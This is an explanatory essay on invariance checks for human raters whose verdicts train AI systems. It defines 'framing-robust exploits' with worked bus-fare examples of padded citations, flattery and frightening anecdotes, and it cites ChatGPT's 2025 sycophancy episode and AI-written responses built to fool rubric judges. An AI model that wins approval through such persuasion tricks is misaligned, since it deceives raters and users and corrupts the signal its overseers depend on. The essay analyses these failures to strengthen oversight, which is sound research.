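# Framing-Robust Exploits of Human Judgment and the Limits of Invariance Checks

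## Human verdicts as a training signal and how they are checked

In an invariance check, a researcher shows someone the same material more than once, changing only its wording, its order or the day of the reading, to see whether their judgment changes. Survey researchers and psychologists have run such tests for decades. Some artificial intelligence (AI) researchers now want them too, because developers train AI systems partly on human opinions of what those systems write. A framing-robust exploit is an AI output that passes the check because readers approve of it for reasons unrelated to its quality and keep approving however anyone rewords or rearranges it.

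### From verdicts to training

A rater is a person whose verdict on an AI output developers use to train or evaluate the AI. The verdict may be a score, a choice between two outputs, or a belief that the rater states after reading. Raters are a large and varied group. OpenAI has thousands of contractors who help improve its models, and several lost the work because they had used AI to do it, according to Cox's *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (2026). Cox's *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (2026) reports that people also read real users' ChatGPT prompts to help improve OpenAI's models. At the high end of pay, recruiters advertise $400 an hour for attorneys who will teach and grade models, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5 system card* lists "preference selection" among the jobs that the company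 gives to crowd workers. Anyone who presses the thumbs-up button under a chatbot's answer may also be acting as a rater, usually without realizing it.

These verdicts shape a model's behavior mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides RLHF into collecting preferences, training a reward model, and optimizing against that reward model.

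Preferences are simple to collect. A rater reads a prompt and two responses, then picks the better one. Some projects instead ask raters to score a single response.

Raters cannot read everything a model writes during training, so developers train a second model to predict what raters would have decided. This is the reward model. It takes in a prompt and a response and gives out one number, and developers usually fit it with a formula known as the Bradley-Terry model. If response A gets the number r(A) and response B gets r(B), the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is

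P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50 percent chance of being chosen. A lead of one point raises a response's chance to about 73 percent, and a lead of two points to about 88 percent. Fitting adjusts the reward model over a large set of comparisons until the responses that raters chose tend to get the higher scores. The formula has no term for truth or usefulness, so by this standard a good reward model is one that predicts raters' verdicts well. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a survey written for statisticians, describes human feedback as noisy, subjective and different from one rater to the next.

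In the last step, the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty that grows as the model drifts from its starting version, which keeps it from producing strange responses just because they score well. In practice, the score often combines several signals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) mentions signals for whether answers are correct, whether they are safe and whether users like them, and the balance among these signals affects how the trained model behaves.

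A reward model can also affect which outputs readers see even if the language model isn't trained any further. In best-of-N selection, the language model writes N responses to a prompt, and the developer keeps the one the reward model scores highest. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, did this with 200 prompts and up to 64 responses to each.

An optimizer is any process that searches for outputs that get high verdicts. Training and best-of-N selection are both optimizers, and so would be a system that planned its answer with the rater's reaction in mind.

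### Work without an answer key

A computer can check some outputs without a rater. It can run a program's tests or compare the answer to a mathematics problem with a known solution, as *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) explains. But such automatic checks fail for the vast majority of real-world tasks, according to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of grading methods. A common workaround is a rubric, which splits quality into explicit criteria that another AI model can score one at a time. Rubrics make grading more orderly, but the result depends heavily on how good the grader is.

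People often ask for things for which nobody has a list of correct answers, such as advice on whether to leave a steady job to care for a parent, the case for a new tax, or a judgment about which of two research proposals is more promising. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) gives several reasons why correct answers may be unavailable. The truth of a forecast is unknown until the date arrives. A judge who jails a suspect never learns whether that suspect would have offended again if released. People may disagree about what the right decision is, especially where fairness is involved. And where a system plays better than any human, as in chess, no human can say whether a particular move was right.

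One answer can be better than another even when there is no answer key. A human verdict is supposed to track an answer's merit, such as its truth, soundness or real usefulness. AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, assumes that an output has a quality someone could know in theory, even if nobody can discern it at the time of rating. Verdicts can then diverge from merit without anyone noticing. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to one of its ChatGPT models after adding thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to the training signal. The update flattered users and validated their doubts and anger, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. The company concluded that user feedback can favor agreeable answers and had probably amplified the problem. Extra effort by raters does not reliably prevent such errors either. In *Confirmation Bias*, by Recchia,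 Mangat and colleagues (2026), participants who researched an AI system's answers online became more confident in those answers even when they were wrong.

Consistency is attractive here because it can be tested without an answer key. Suppose a forecaster gives Argentina a 50 percent chance of winning the World Cup and a 40 percent chance of getting through the group stage. A team cannot win without getting through, so at least one of the numbers must be wrong, and this can be known before the tournament is played. Fluri and colleagues generalize this: if inputs satisfy some relation P, their true answers must satisfy a relation Q. When the inputs satisfy P but the answers violate Q, the check shows that at least one answer is wrong, without identifying which one. Invariance is the simplest case, in which equivalent inputs should get the same answer. When they rotated or mirrored chess positions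 in ways that could not affect the game, a chess engine far stronger than any human sometimes changed its estimate of a player's winning chances by as much as 69 percent.

Developers already test finished models along these lines. Anthropic (2026) gives its Claude models 1,350 pairs of political requests that ask for the same thing from opposite sides, and another Claude model judges whether the two answers match in depth and quality. This test doesn't require anyone to decide which side is right. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) call for the same scrutiny of the people who supply the training signal. They criticize the field for focusing on how to process verdicts while hardly asking what the verdicts measure.

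### One check from start to finish

An invariance check tests whether a rater's verdict stays the same when only the framing or the rater's state changes. Framing is how fixed content is presented, including its wording and order. Rater state is the rater's temporary condition, such as mood, fatigue or time pressure.

Suppose a city council asks an AI system whether to abolish bus fares. The system recommends abolishing them, gives three reasons and acknowledges one drawback. A rater gives the answer 78 out of 100 for how well it makes its case.

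The checker then writes a paraphrase that keeps every claim, figure and hedge but rewords the sentences around them. This is hard, because dropping even one "probably" changes the content as well as the framing. Software offers limited help in checking this. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked eight people to rate how similar in meaning 90 pairs of AI responses were. A common automatic measure, which converts each whole response into a list of numbers and compares the lists, had a correlation of 0.417 with the human ratings. Matching the responses sentence by sentence raised the correlation to 0.606, but a careful human reader would still have plenty to catch.

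The checker next makes a reordered version, moving the drawback from the end to the beginning and the strongest reason from first to last. If one step of an argument relies on another, the checker has to keep those two in order. When the rater is choosing between two responses, the equivalent is to swap which one appears on the left.

The last step is to have the rater score the original again on another day. The text is identical, so any change in the score comes from the rater. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that on several political issues, people who answered the same question months apart gave answers that were close to random. The checker should hide the earlier score from the rater, because people easily accept verdicts they never gave as their own. Wu had 50 participants choose between AI responses, then sometimes showed them the response they had rejected,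 labeled as their choice, and asked why they had chosen it. In 91 percent of these trials, the participant did not notice the swap.

The same rater should not read all the versions in one sitting, because they will remember their earlier verdict and repeat it. The checker can leave days between readings, or randomly split a larger group of raters and give each part a different version. Splitting the group is quicker, but it compares only averages, so it can miss shifts in individual verdicts that go in opposite directions and cancel out.

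Here is how the verdicts of two imaginary raters might look:

| Version | First rater | Second rater |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 78 | 78 |
| Paraphrase | 74 | 75 |
| Reordered | 81 | 46 |
| Original, another day | 72 | 70 |

Some variation in scores is normal, so the checker needs a tolerance. For texts that mean the same thing, Ghafouri and colleagues count a difference of up to 15 points on a 100-point scale as consistent and anything over 30 as strongly inconsistent. The first rater passes because their scores span nine points. Their score for an unchanged text also moved six points, so the four-point drop for the paraphrase means very little. The second rater fails the order check because they took off 32 points when the drawback came first.

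Human raters contradict themselves often enough to make consistency checks worthwhile. In the study behind *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days, with their earlier choices hidden, and favored the same response 68 percent of the time. The figure was 74 percent where they had first called a response much better and 59 percent where they had called it slightly better. The sample was small, but because of this difference the researchers built their model on the strong preferences alone. In one public dataset that Ghafouri and colleagues examined, a rater scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In another, where raters scored how harmful requests were, 16.7 percent of the ratings on pairs with equivalent meaning differed by more than 30 points. Removing the least consistent raters from that dataset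 reversed the majority judgment of harmfulness for 18.6 percent of the requests.

Consistent verdicts can still measure the wrong thing. The same researchers point out that a rater who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will give consistent scores, even if the people running the project meant something else by the word.

### Fragile and framing-robust exploits

An exploit is an input that wins a favorable verdict by a route that does not depend on merit, whether or not anyone intended it to. ("Input" because the AI's output is what goes into the rater's judgment.)

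A fragile exploit stops working when the framing or the rater's state changes. Suppose an AI system recommends a risky operation, writing that 90 percent of patients survive it, and the rater finds the advice convincing. If the advice is paraphrased to say that 10 percent of patients die, which is the same fact, the rater no longer approves. The change in verdict shows that the rater was persuaded by the original wording.

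A framing-robust exploit still works after the changes an invariance check makes. In the bus fare example, suppose the answer cites eighteen studies by name, none of which measured what happens when a city abolishes fares. The rater does not look them up, but takes the long list as a sign of careful work and scores the answer highly. Paraphrasing or reordering the answer leaves all eighteen studies in place, and on another day the rater, rested or tired, applies the same rule of thumb and reaches the same score. A sensitivity test, which checks whether the verdict changes when merit changes, would expose this exploit. The test would substitute eighteen studies that do bear on the question and check whether the score goes up.

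Invariance checks are necessary to detect verdicts that change when only the framing or the rater's state has changed, and so don't depend on merit alone. They are not sufficient, because a capable optimizer could find framing-robust exploits, which persuade raters for bad reasons in every wording, order and mood the checkers try.

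## What makes a persuasive input an exploit

An exploit cannot be defined as an input that fails an invariance check. Under that definition, invariance checks would catch every exploit, no experiment would be needed to show it, and "framing-robust exploit" would be a contradiction. Yet raters would still approve the bus fare answer with its eighteen irrelevant studies. The definition would also cover inputs that have nothing wrong with them. For example, a sound answer fails the check if the same rater gives it 78 in the morning and 45 at midnight.

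The definition therefore has to explain what "a route that does not depend on merit" means without mentioning wording, order or mood. Research on manipulation offers no agreed definition to borrow. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers disagree about how to separate harmful manipulation from legitimate influence. There are four main candidates. An input might be an exploit because:

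- the verdict is wrong (the wrong-verdict definition);
- the verdict would have been the same had the merit been absent (the counterfactual definition);
- the rater would disown the verdict on learning how it came about (the disowning definition);
- the optimizer selected the input because it persuades and not because it is sound (the selection definition).

### Five answers about free buses

Suppose developers train an AI system on raters' approval, and it then writes five answers about abolishing bus fares. The rater accepts each answer's main claim. In this example, an answer's merit is whether that claim is true.

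- The padded answer predicts that free buses would raise ridership. This is true, but the only support is the list of eighteen irrelevant studies. The system would have given the same list for a city where ridership would stay flat.
- The flattering answer makes a sound argument for the same prediction and also praises the rater's rare insight. Either the argument or the praise would have been enough to convince the rater.
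- The fairness answer recommends free buses because they would help the lowest-paid residents get to work. They would. The rater cares about this on reflection, and checks a route map before agreeing.
- The expert answer passes on a correct forecast by a transport economist whose forecasts nearly always come true. The rater cannot assess the forecast and trusts the economist.
- The frightening answer claims that free buses would cut road deaths, which is false, and describes one child's death in detail. Someone then explains to the rater that the system used the story because such stories win approval, and that it is no evidence for the claim. The rater is glad to have been shaken up and still believes the claim.

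### A wrong verdict

The wrong-verdict definition counts only the frightening answer as an exploit, because the other four claims are true. The definition is simple, but it misses the padded answer. This problem goes back to Plato's *Theaetetus*, where Socrates argues that true opinion is not enough for knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* gives the example of a lawyer who uses sophistry to lead a jury to a belief that happens to be true. If developers trained a system on that jury's verdicts, they would be rewarding sophistry, and the system might later use it to defend a guilty client.

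One repair is to define merit as the soundness of the argument rather than the truth of the conclusion. Approving the padded answer then counts as a mistake. But approving the flattering answer still doesn't, because its argument is sound, even though the same praise would have won approval for a bad argument just as easily. The fairness answer is also a problem, because someone who cares more about the city's budget may think the recommendation is wrong. The definition therefore works only after somebody has decided whose values count.

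### The same verdict without the merit

The counterfactual definition borrows from the theory of knowledge. In 1981 the philosopher Robert Nozick proposed that knowing something takes more than believing it and being right. As Nozick put it in *Knowledge and Scepticism* (1988), an abridgment of that work, a person S who knows that p must also meet this condition:

If p were not true, S would not believe that p.

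Philosophers call this sensitivity. It concerns only what would happen if p were false and the world otherwise differed as little as possible, so a belief can be sensitive even if a mistake is logically possible. Nozick gives an example of a belief that isn't sensitive, in which two people are in his office. He has good evidence that the first owns a Ford, so he concludes that someone in the office owns one. The first person doesn't, but the second, a stranger, does. His belief is true and reasonable, but he would have held it even if nobody there had owned a Ford, so he doesn't know it.

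Under this condition, an input to a rater is an exploit if it gets a favorable verdict and would have gotten it even without the merit. The padded answer is an exploit because its eighteen studies would have persuaded the rater even if the prediction had been false. The fairness answer is not an exploit, because if the buses had not reached the poorer districts, the rater would have seen this on the map.

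The flattering answer is also an exploit, even though its argument is sound. The argument's merit helped cause the verdict, but so did the praise, which would have been enough on its own. Nozick points out that a belief can fail the sensitivity condition even when the fact is one of its two sufficient causes.

The expert answer passes because the economist would almost certainly have forecast flat ridership if ridership were going to stay flat. This holds only if the system reports experts honestly. If it would have invented an endorsement for a false forecast, the rater's trust no longer tracks whether the forecast is true. Other informative cues, such as a political party's endorsement, work the same way.

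The frightening answer trivially meets the counterfactual definition of an exploit, which is that the rater would still approve if the merit were absent. The answer has no merit, and the rater approves it anyway. By the same reasoning, every wrong favorable verdict counts as an exploit, and so do some correct ones.

Nozick adds a second condition, that if p were true, S would believe it. In an example he takes from Gilbert Harman, a dictator dies and the first newspapers report it, but then all the media falsely deny it. One person misses the denials and keeps believing the truth, but would have stopped believing it on hearing them. When an output has merit, an invariance check tests something close to this condition, namely whether approval survives small changes in circumstances. A verdict can meet one condition and fail the other, so the counterfactual definition leaves open whether exploits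 can pass invariance checks.

### A verdict the rater would disown

People sometimes reject a belief once they find out how they acquired it. The philosopher Bernard Williams based a test for political beliefs on this. *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints* (Aytac, 2021) quotes the test's central idea that someone who learns that they accept a moral claim solely because of another's power has "no reason to go on accepting it". A rater who learns that none of the eighteen studies measured the effect of free buses is in a similar position.

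A rater has to reflect on a verdict to disown it, and philosophers' standard account of how to do that is reflective equilibrium. A person adjusts their judgments and their general principles to each other until the two agree. Most versions start from what John Rawls called considered judgments, which people make when they are well informed, are not scared or upset, and have nothing to gain or lose. These requirements remove many effects of rater state, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* notes that someone can meet them all and still be confident in a gross mistake.

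The rater also needs to know what sort of explanation should count against a verdict. One proposal is that manipulation bypasses reason. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), this is too narrow if "bypassing" means cutting out deliberation altogether, as people imagine subliminal advertising does, because guilt trips and peer pressure wouldn't count. It is too broad if "bypassing" means any influence that isn't rational, because dressing up for a job interview would count. Deference to experts is also a problem. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, observes that people often accept testimony at face value because they find the source credible, and that this is hardly manipulation.

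Other philosophers think manipulation misuses reason. Claudia Mills describes the manipulator as someone who offers bad reasons disguised as good ones. Massimo Renzo argues that manipulators exploit people's ability to respond to reasons, leading them to do the wrong thing, or the right thing for the wrong reason. Moti Gorin holds that manipulation is influence that deliberately fails to track reasons, whether or not it bypasses anyone's rationality. The padded answer fits these accounts better, because the rater does reason, inferring from a long list of studies that the author was careful. A similar idea appears in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), where rational persuasion succeeds only if the evidence withstands the person's scrutiny. But according to the encyclopedia's entry on manipulation, these accounts have to settle which kinds of reasons manipulation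 interferes with, since there are many, including moral, prudential and subjective ones.

The padded answer is an exploit under the disowning definition. The rater would probably stand by the verdict on the flattering answer after rereading it without the praise, and would have no reason to disown the verdicts on the fairness and expert answers. The frightening answer is not an exploit either, since the rater heard the explanation and kept the belief. This last case shows the definition's main weakness, which is that a capable optimizer could win the rater's endorsement by the same means as the verdict. Klenk imagines a system that changes its users' views of what counts as manipulation, so that they see being tricked as legitimate persuasion. Nozick describes an extreme case in which psychologists stimulate the brain of a person floating in a tank and could give that person both an argument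 that nobody could be in such a tank and the feeling that the argument is convincing.

A rater might also disown too much. Srinivasan, in *Whistling a Thin Tune*, discusses what she calls genealogical anxiety, the worry that a belief's accidental origins discredit it. Most people who believe in equal rights would probably believe something else if they had grown up under an absolute monarchy, but it isn't obvious that they should therefore give it up. Similarly, a rater who hears that a system learned to write from thumbs-up clicks may reject a sound verdict.

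### An input selected because it persuades

The selection definition concerns where the input came from. It resembles an account of manipulation that Klenk defends, on which influence is manipulative when it aims to be effective and its method was not chosen to reveal reasons. Nobody has to intend to trick anyone. In his example, a website owner runs an automated test that compares page designs and installs whichever one sells most. The winning design may make it exhausting to cancel a subscription, even though the owner wanted only sales and never considered how the page produced them.

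Training on raters' approval works similarly. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) argues that systems that can easily influence people will often have an incentive to do so, because their rewards depend on what people do. All five answers about free buses came from this kind of training, so they are all exploits by the selection definition, including the honest report of a reliable forecast. Klenk recognizes that his account risks classifying every generative AI system as manipulative. He suggests comparing what the system wrote with what it would have written if it had aimed to reveal reasons. That would separate the fairness answer from the frightening one, but someone must first work out what a system with that aim would have written.

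The selection definition can also classify two identical texts differently. If a second developer selected answers for soundness alone and got the expert answer word for word, that copy would not be an exploit. A checker who had only the text and the rater could not tell which was the exploit.

### The working definition and its costs

The four definitions classify the answers as follows:

| Answer | Wrong verdict | Same verdict without merit | Rater would disown it | Selected to persuade |
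|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padded | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Flattering | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Fairness | No | No | No | Yes |
| Expert | No | No | No | Yes |
| Frightening | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

The counterfactual definition is the best of the four for judging checks on raters. It covers the padded answer, which the wrong-verdict definition misses, and the frightening answer, which the disowning definition misses. It does not classify the fairness and expert answers as exploits. A sensitivity test can also measure whether an input meets this definition, though in practice the result will be a matter of degree. For example, if a score falls from 78 to 70 when the argument stops being sound, most of the score did not depend on soundness.

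Philosophers have found many faults in sensitivity as a condition on knowledge, and most epistemologists now reject it, according to the encyclopedia's entry on knowledge. Barrington's *Where Tracking Loses Traction* gives thirteen new counterexamples to Nozick's theory. Some of these faults matter less here because an exploit is not simply the opposite of knowledge, but several still apply.

One difficulty concerns claims whose falsity would leave no trace. Suppose an answer convinces a rater that nobody has altered the city's ridership figures in a way that no audit could detect. The claim is true and sensible to believe, but the rater would believe it even if it were false, so the answer counts as an exploit. In the theory of knowledge, the same feature produces the odd result that someone can know they have hands without knowing that they aren't a handless victim of a deceiving demon.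 Many philosophers prefer a condition called safety, which requires that a belief be true in all nearby situations where the person holds it. Undetectable tampering is a remote possibility, so the rater's belief is safe. But safety is hard to apply until someone settles which situations are nearby.

A judgment can also be sensitive by luck. Saul Kripke imagined a county where real barns are always red and fake ones always green. A driver who doesn't know this sees a red barn. The driver's belief that it is a red barn is sensitive, but the belief that it is a barn is not. Similarly, suppose a system happens to put its sound answers in tables and its unsound ones in plain paragraphs, and a rater likes tables. The rater's approval tracks merit, so the tables are not exploits. They become exploits once an optimizer starts putting unsound answers in tables too.

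The definition also covers honest mistakes. If a rater approves a false answer after carefully checking a figure against an official source that contains a misprint, the answer is still an exploit. This matters little for training, because the verdict has the same effect on a reward model fitted to it whether the rater was careless, unlucky or deceived.

Finally, someone has to decide what else would have been different if the answer had lacked merit. If a checker puts a false forecast under the economist's name, the rater might still accept it. That does not make the original answer an exploit, because the economist would not have made the false forecast.

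The thesis about invariance checks means something different under each definition of an exploit. Under the wrong-verdict definition, it means that people can be consistently wrong, which any long-lived popular misconception already proves. Under the disowning definition, a full explanation to the rater would expose every exploit, and inputs that also win the rater's endorsement would not count as exploits. Under the selection definition, the thesis is true if even one answer from an approval-trained system passes an invariance check, even an excellent answer. Under the counterfactual definition, it means that some inputs keep their favorable verdicts when checkers change the framing or the rater's state, and also when checkers remove the input's merit.

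## What passing or failing an invariance check shows

If a rater's verdict changes between two presentations that really are equivalent, the rater has made a mistake. A verdict that stays the same may be right both times or wrong both times. More careful checking cannot settle which, because a consistency check compares verdicts only with each other and not with the correct answer.

### What a violation proves

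Fluri and colleagues designed their consistency rules for AI models, but a human rater can take the model's place. Let x₁, x₂ and so on be inputs, let y₁, y₂ and so on be their unknown correct answers, and let f(x) be the verdict on x. Each rule then has the form:

If P(x₁, x₂, …), then Q(y₁, y₂, …).

If the inputs satisfy P but the verdicts f(x₁), f(x₂), … violate Q, at least one verdict is wrong, because the correct answers would satisfy Q. The checker only needs to tell whether P and Q hold. In an invariance check, P means that the inputs are the same answer presented in two ways, and Q means that their scores are equal or nearly equal.

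When verdicts are numbers, a violation also puts a lower limit on the size of the mistake. Suppose an answer deserves the score m, and a rater gives it v₁ in one presentation and v₂ in another. Then

|v₁ − m| + |v₂ − m| ≥ |v₁ − v₂|,

so at least one score is off by at least half the gap. One imaginary rater gave the bus fare answer 78 in its original order and 46 with the drawback first. At least one of those scores was off by 16 points or more, but the answer could deserve 78, 46, or something else entirely. There is no matching upper limit. Two identical scores can both be wrong by as much as the scale allows.

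In 2023, Fluri and colleagues tested the chess engine Leela Chess Zero on 200,000 random positions without pawns. The engine rates positions from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. Rotating or mirroring the board shifted its rating by more than 0.05 for 20.2 percent of the positions and by more than 0.25 for 0.6 percent. The researchers also asked OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo to forecast 104 events, wording each question in several ways. Forecasts for the same event differed by more than 20 percentage points in 12.5 percent of cases for GPT-4 and 30.8 percent for GPT-3.5-turbo. Chance variation, which they measured by repeating identical questions, accounted for less than a fifth of these large differences.

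### What a pass leaves open

Fluri and colleagues warn that passing an invariance check does not rule out errors. One reason is that checkers try only some of the possible presentations. In another of their experiments, a model predicted whether a legal case involved a human rights violation. Paraphrasing a randomly chosen fact in the case rarely changed the prediction, but paraphrasing the fact to which the model gave the most weight flipped half of its "no violation" predictions. They could find that fact by looking inside the model, whereas someone checking a human rater has to guess which fact matters most.

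A more thorough search will uncover more fragile exploits, but not a mistake that is the same in every presentation. The researchers also asked GPT-3.5-turbo whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, then altered the suspects' criminal records. The model denied bail at first and then granted it to the same suspect with a worse record in only 5 percent of cases. They suggest that the model was so consistent because each record held only a few facts, which made a simple rule easy to apply, and they add that its decisions were not necessarily legally correct. A judge who denied bail to everyone with a previous conviction would always pass this check, even if the policy were bad.

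### Merit, bias and the effects that vary

A simple model of a rater's score shows why some mistakes never appear in an invariance check. Suppose a rater scores one answer in several presentations, numbered by i. Each score is a sum:

vᵢ = m + b + fᵢ + sᵢ + eᵢ

- m is the answer's merit, on the rater's scale.
- b is constant bias, the points that the answer gains or loses in every presentation for reasons other than merit.
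- fᵢ is the effect of the framing.
- sᵢ is the effect of the rater's state.
- eᵢ is noise, the variation that nobody can trace to a cause.

The difference between the scores for presentations i and j is

vᵢ − vⱼ = (fᵢ − fⱼ) + (sᵢ − sⱼ) + (eᵢ − eⱼ).

Merit and constant bias are the same in both presentations, so they cancel when one score is subtracted from the other. An invariance check depends only on such differences, so its result would be the same whether the constant bias b was zero or four points.

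The bias is constant across presentations of one answer, but it can differ between answers, and those differences can put answers in the wrong order. A rater who adds two points to everything leaves the ranking intact and does no harm to a reward model that learns from comparisons, since the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two responses' scores. But a rater who adds four points only to answers with long lists of studies can put a bad answer above a good one.

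Whether an effect counts as bias or framing also depends on which changes the checker tries. If every version of an answer has the same confident tone, the points the tone earns are part of b. If the checker adds a version in a flatter tone, those points become part of the framing effect, and the check can detect them. An exploit is therefore framing-robust only relative to a particular set of changes.

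Suppose a rater reads three answers in four versions each, on different days, and scores them out of 10:

| Answer | Merit | Original | Paraphrased | Reordered | Paraphrased and reordered | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound answer | 7 | 7.1 | 6.9 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Fragile exploit | 4 | 8.5 | 5.0 | 4.2 | 4.3 | 5.5 |
| Robust exploit | 4 | 8.1 | 7.9 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |

On the original versions alone, the fragile exploit scores highest and the sound answer lowest. Suppose the checker discards any answer whose highest and lowest scores are more than 0.5 apart. This removes the fragile exploit, whose scores span 4.3 points. The robust exploit then ranks first, one point ahead of the sound answer, even though the sound answer has three points more merit. A developer who keeps only the top answer gets one with a merit of 4, the same as before the check.

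Changing the threshold does not separate the robust exploit from the sound answer. Each of the exploit's scores is exactly one point above the sound answer's score in the same column, so the two vary by the same amount. A limit of 0.1 would discard both, and a limit of 0.3 would keep both. Averaging the four scores moves the fragile exploit below the sound answer, but the robust exploit still ranks first. Without the robust exploit in the set, the same check would have ranked the sound answer first. The check's usefulness therefore depends on how many of the high-scoring answers are robust exploits, and an optimizer can raise that number.

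### Reliability and validity

Psychologists have dealt with this problem for more than a century, because they too measure things they cannot observe directly. They call a measurement reliable if repeating it gives similar results, and valid if it tracks what they want to measure. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), which examines AI models as judges of text, applies the same distinction, treating random errors as a problem of reliability and systematic errors as a problem of validity.

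Classical test theory, the standard mathematical treatment, splits an observed score x into a true score t and a random error e. Reliability is the share of the variation in observed scores that comes from true scores:

reliability = variance(t) / variance(x)

The textbook chapter *Classical Test Theory and the Measurement of Reliability* shows that reliability equals the squared correlation between observed scores and true scores. If reliability is 0.81, for example, the observed scores have a correlation of 0.9 with the true scores.

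The term "true score" is misleading because psychologists define it as the average someone would get over endless repetitions, and that average may be wrong. In the chapter's example, students flip a coin before stating their age, then add a year for heads or subtract one for tails. Over many flips, each student's average approaches their real age. But if every student also took off five years out of vanity, the averages would approach a number five years too low, and more flips would not reveal the error. Likewise, if framing, state and noise average out to zero, a rater's true score for an answer is m + b, its merit plus its constant bias.

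Random error weakens the correlation between two measurements, as the psychologist Charles Spearman showed in 1904. If validity means the correlation between a rater's scores and merit, then his result gives

validity = correlation(t, m) × √reliability.

A correlation cannot exceed 1, so validity cannot exceed the square root of reliability. Scores with a reliability of 0.49 can correlate with merit at no more than 0.7, however good the rater's underlying judgment is. In this sense, consistency is necessary for accuracy. Perfect reliability raises this limit to 1, but true scores may still have no correlation with merit, or even a negative one. In the table above, the robust exploit has the higher true score and the lower merit.

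Scores can have a small spread and still be unreliable. A rater who gives every answer a 7 passes every invariance check, and *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses such a judge to prove that invariance does not limit how insensitive to merit a judge can be. If that rater's scores varied slightly at random, they would still pass a check on spread, but their reliability would be zero because none of the variation would come from differences between answers.

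Reliability also depends on which answers the rater sees. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had the AI model Claude Haiku 4.5 mark short science answers against ten-point checklists. Zhu then calculated a common reliability coefficient, which reflects how consistently the points on a checklist rank the answers. The coefficient was 0.522 for the model's marks and 0.523 for an error-free answer key. In simulations at the model's actual error rate of 4.7 percent, it ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending only on how much the answers differed in quality. The 0.522 therefore mostly reflects the set of answers rather than how well the model marked them.

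Repeated mistakes can even make a judge look more reliable. The model in Zhu's experiment was lenient, accepting 10.4 percent of the points missing from answers and rejecting only 0.1 percent of those present. Its errors clustered in particular questions and answers. When Zhu scattered errors at random at the same rates, the coefficient fell to 0.47 on average.

### Paraphrase stability and gaming

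In *PReMISE*, Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026) measured reliability and resistance to gaming separately for AI judges that score responses using a rubric. To measure paraphrase stability, they reworded each criterion five ways and calculated how similarly the judge ranked responses under the different wordings, with 1 meaning identical rankings. To measure gaming, they had another AI model write 500 responses per criterion meant to score well while violating the criterion's intent. The Verified Fool Rate is the share of these attempts that the judge scored at least 7 out of 10 and that a third model identified as exploits.

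They compared rubrics from six methods, including their own:

| Method | Paraphrase stability | Verified Fool Rate |
|---|---|---|
| AgentEval | 0.70 | 33% |
| PReMISE | 0.60 | 46% |
| CritiQ | 0.59 | 44% |
| AutoRule | 0.59 | 50% |
| Inverse CAI | 0.54 | 52% |
| Auto-Rubric | 0.37 | 30% |

A rubric's stability does not reliably indicate how hard it is to game. The rubrics with the highest and lowest stability were the two hardest to game. Within a single dataset of human preferences, the AgentEval and Inverse CAI rubrics both had high stability, at 0.79 and 0.70, and nearly equal agreement between judges, but their fool rates were 30 percent and 69 percent.

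Roy and colleagues also rewrote their own criteria to close loopholes. This cut the fool rate from 46.4 to 36.0 percent, but paraphrase stability rose only from 0.60 to 0.61. Someone who measured only stability would have missed almost all of the improvement.

This evidence is indirect for human raters. All the judges were AI models, and the researchers paraphrased the rubric, whereas an invariance check on a rater paraphrases the answer. They did not reword the successful exploits to see which would still work, so the fool rate includes both fragile and framing-robust exploits. The model that identified exploits also made mistakes, and its labels had a precision of 72.7 percent when measured against the majority view of three people.

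### When a changed verdict is reasonable

The argument that consistency is necessary holds only if the presentations are equivalent. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman argued in 1986 that any theory of rational choice must require the same decision under equivalent descriptions. On this view, someone who rates beef more highly when it is described as "75% lean" than as "25% fat" is making a mistake.

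Sher and McKenzie doubt that such descriptions give a reader the same information. Their encyclopedia entry *Framing Effects* discusses experiments in which people gave a research team more money after reading its success rate than after reading the corresponding failure rate. Each rate implies the other, but people are more likely to mention the success rate of a team that impresses them, so a reader can learn something from the choice of rate. Their 2006 paper *Information leakage from logically equivalent frames* introduced the idea of information equivalence for this reason. Logically equivalent descriptions are not information equivalent if the choice between them tells the reader something relevant.

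The same reasoning applies to raters' verdicts. A surgeon who says 90 percent of patients survive an operation probably thinks those are good odds, while one who says 10 percent die may be urging caution. Similarly, someone who puts the main drawback of free buses first may be implying that it outweighs the benefits. The rater who took 32 points off the reordered answer could have been responding sensibly to that implication.

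Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How syntax promotes stereotypes*, found that readers do draw inferences of this kind. In their experiments, 1,593 people read reports that two groups were equally good at math. Some read that girls do as well as boys, which subtly makes boys the standard, and others read the reverse. Participants then said which group was naturally more skilled. A separate test, using invented groups, measured how well they could work out what a speaker implies. People who did better on that test were more likely to pick the group that the sentence implied was better, including when the reports compared groups without a math stereotype, such as people from Montana and Wyoming.

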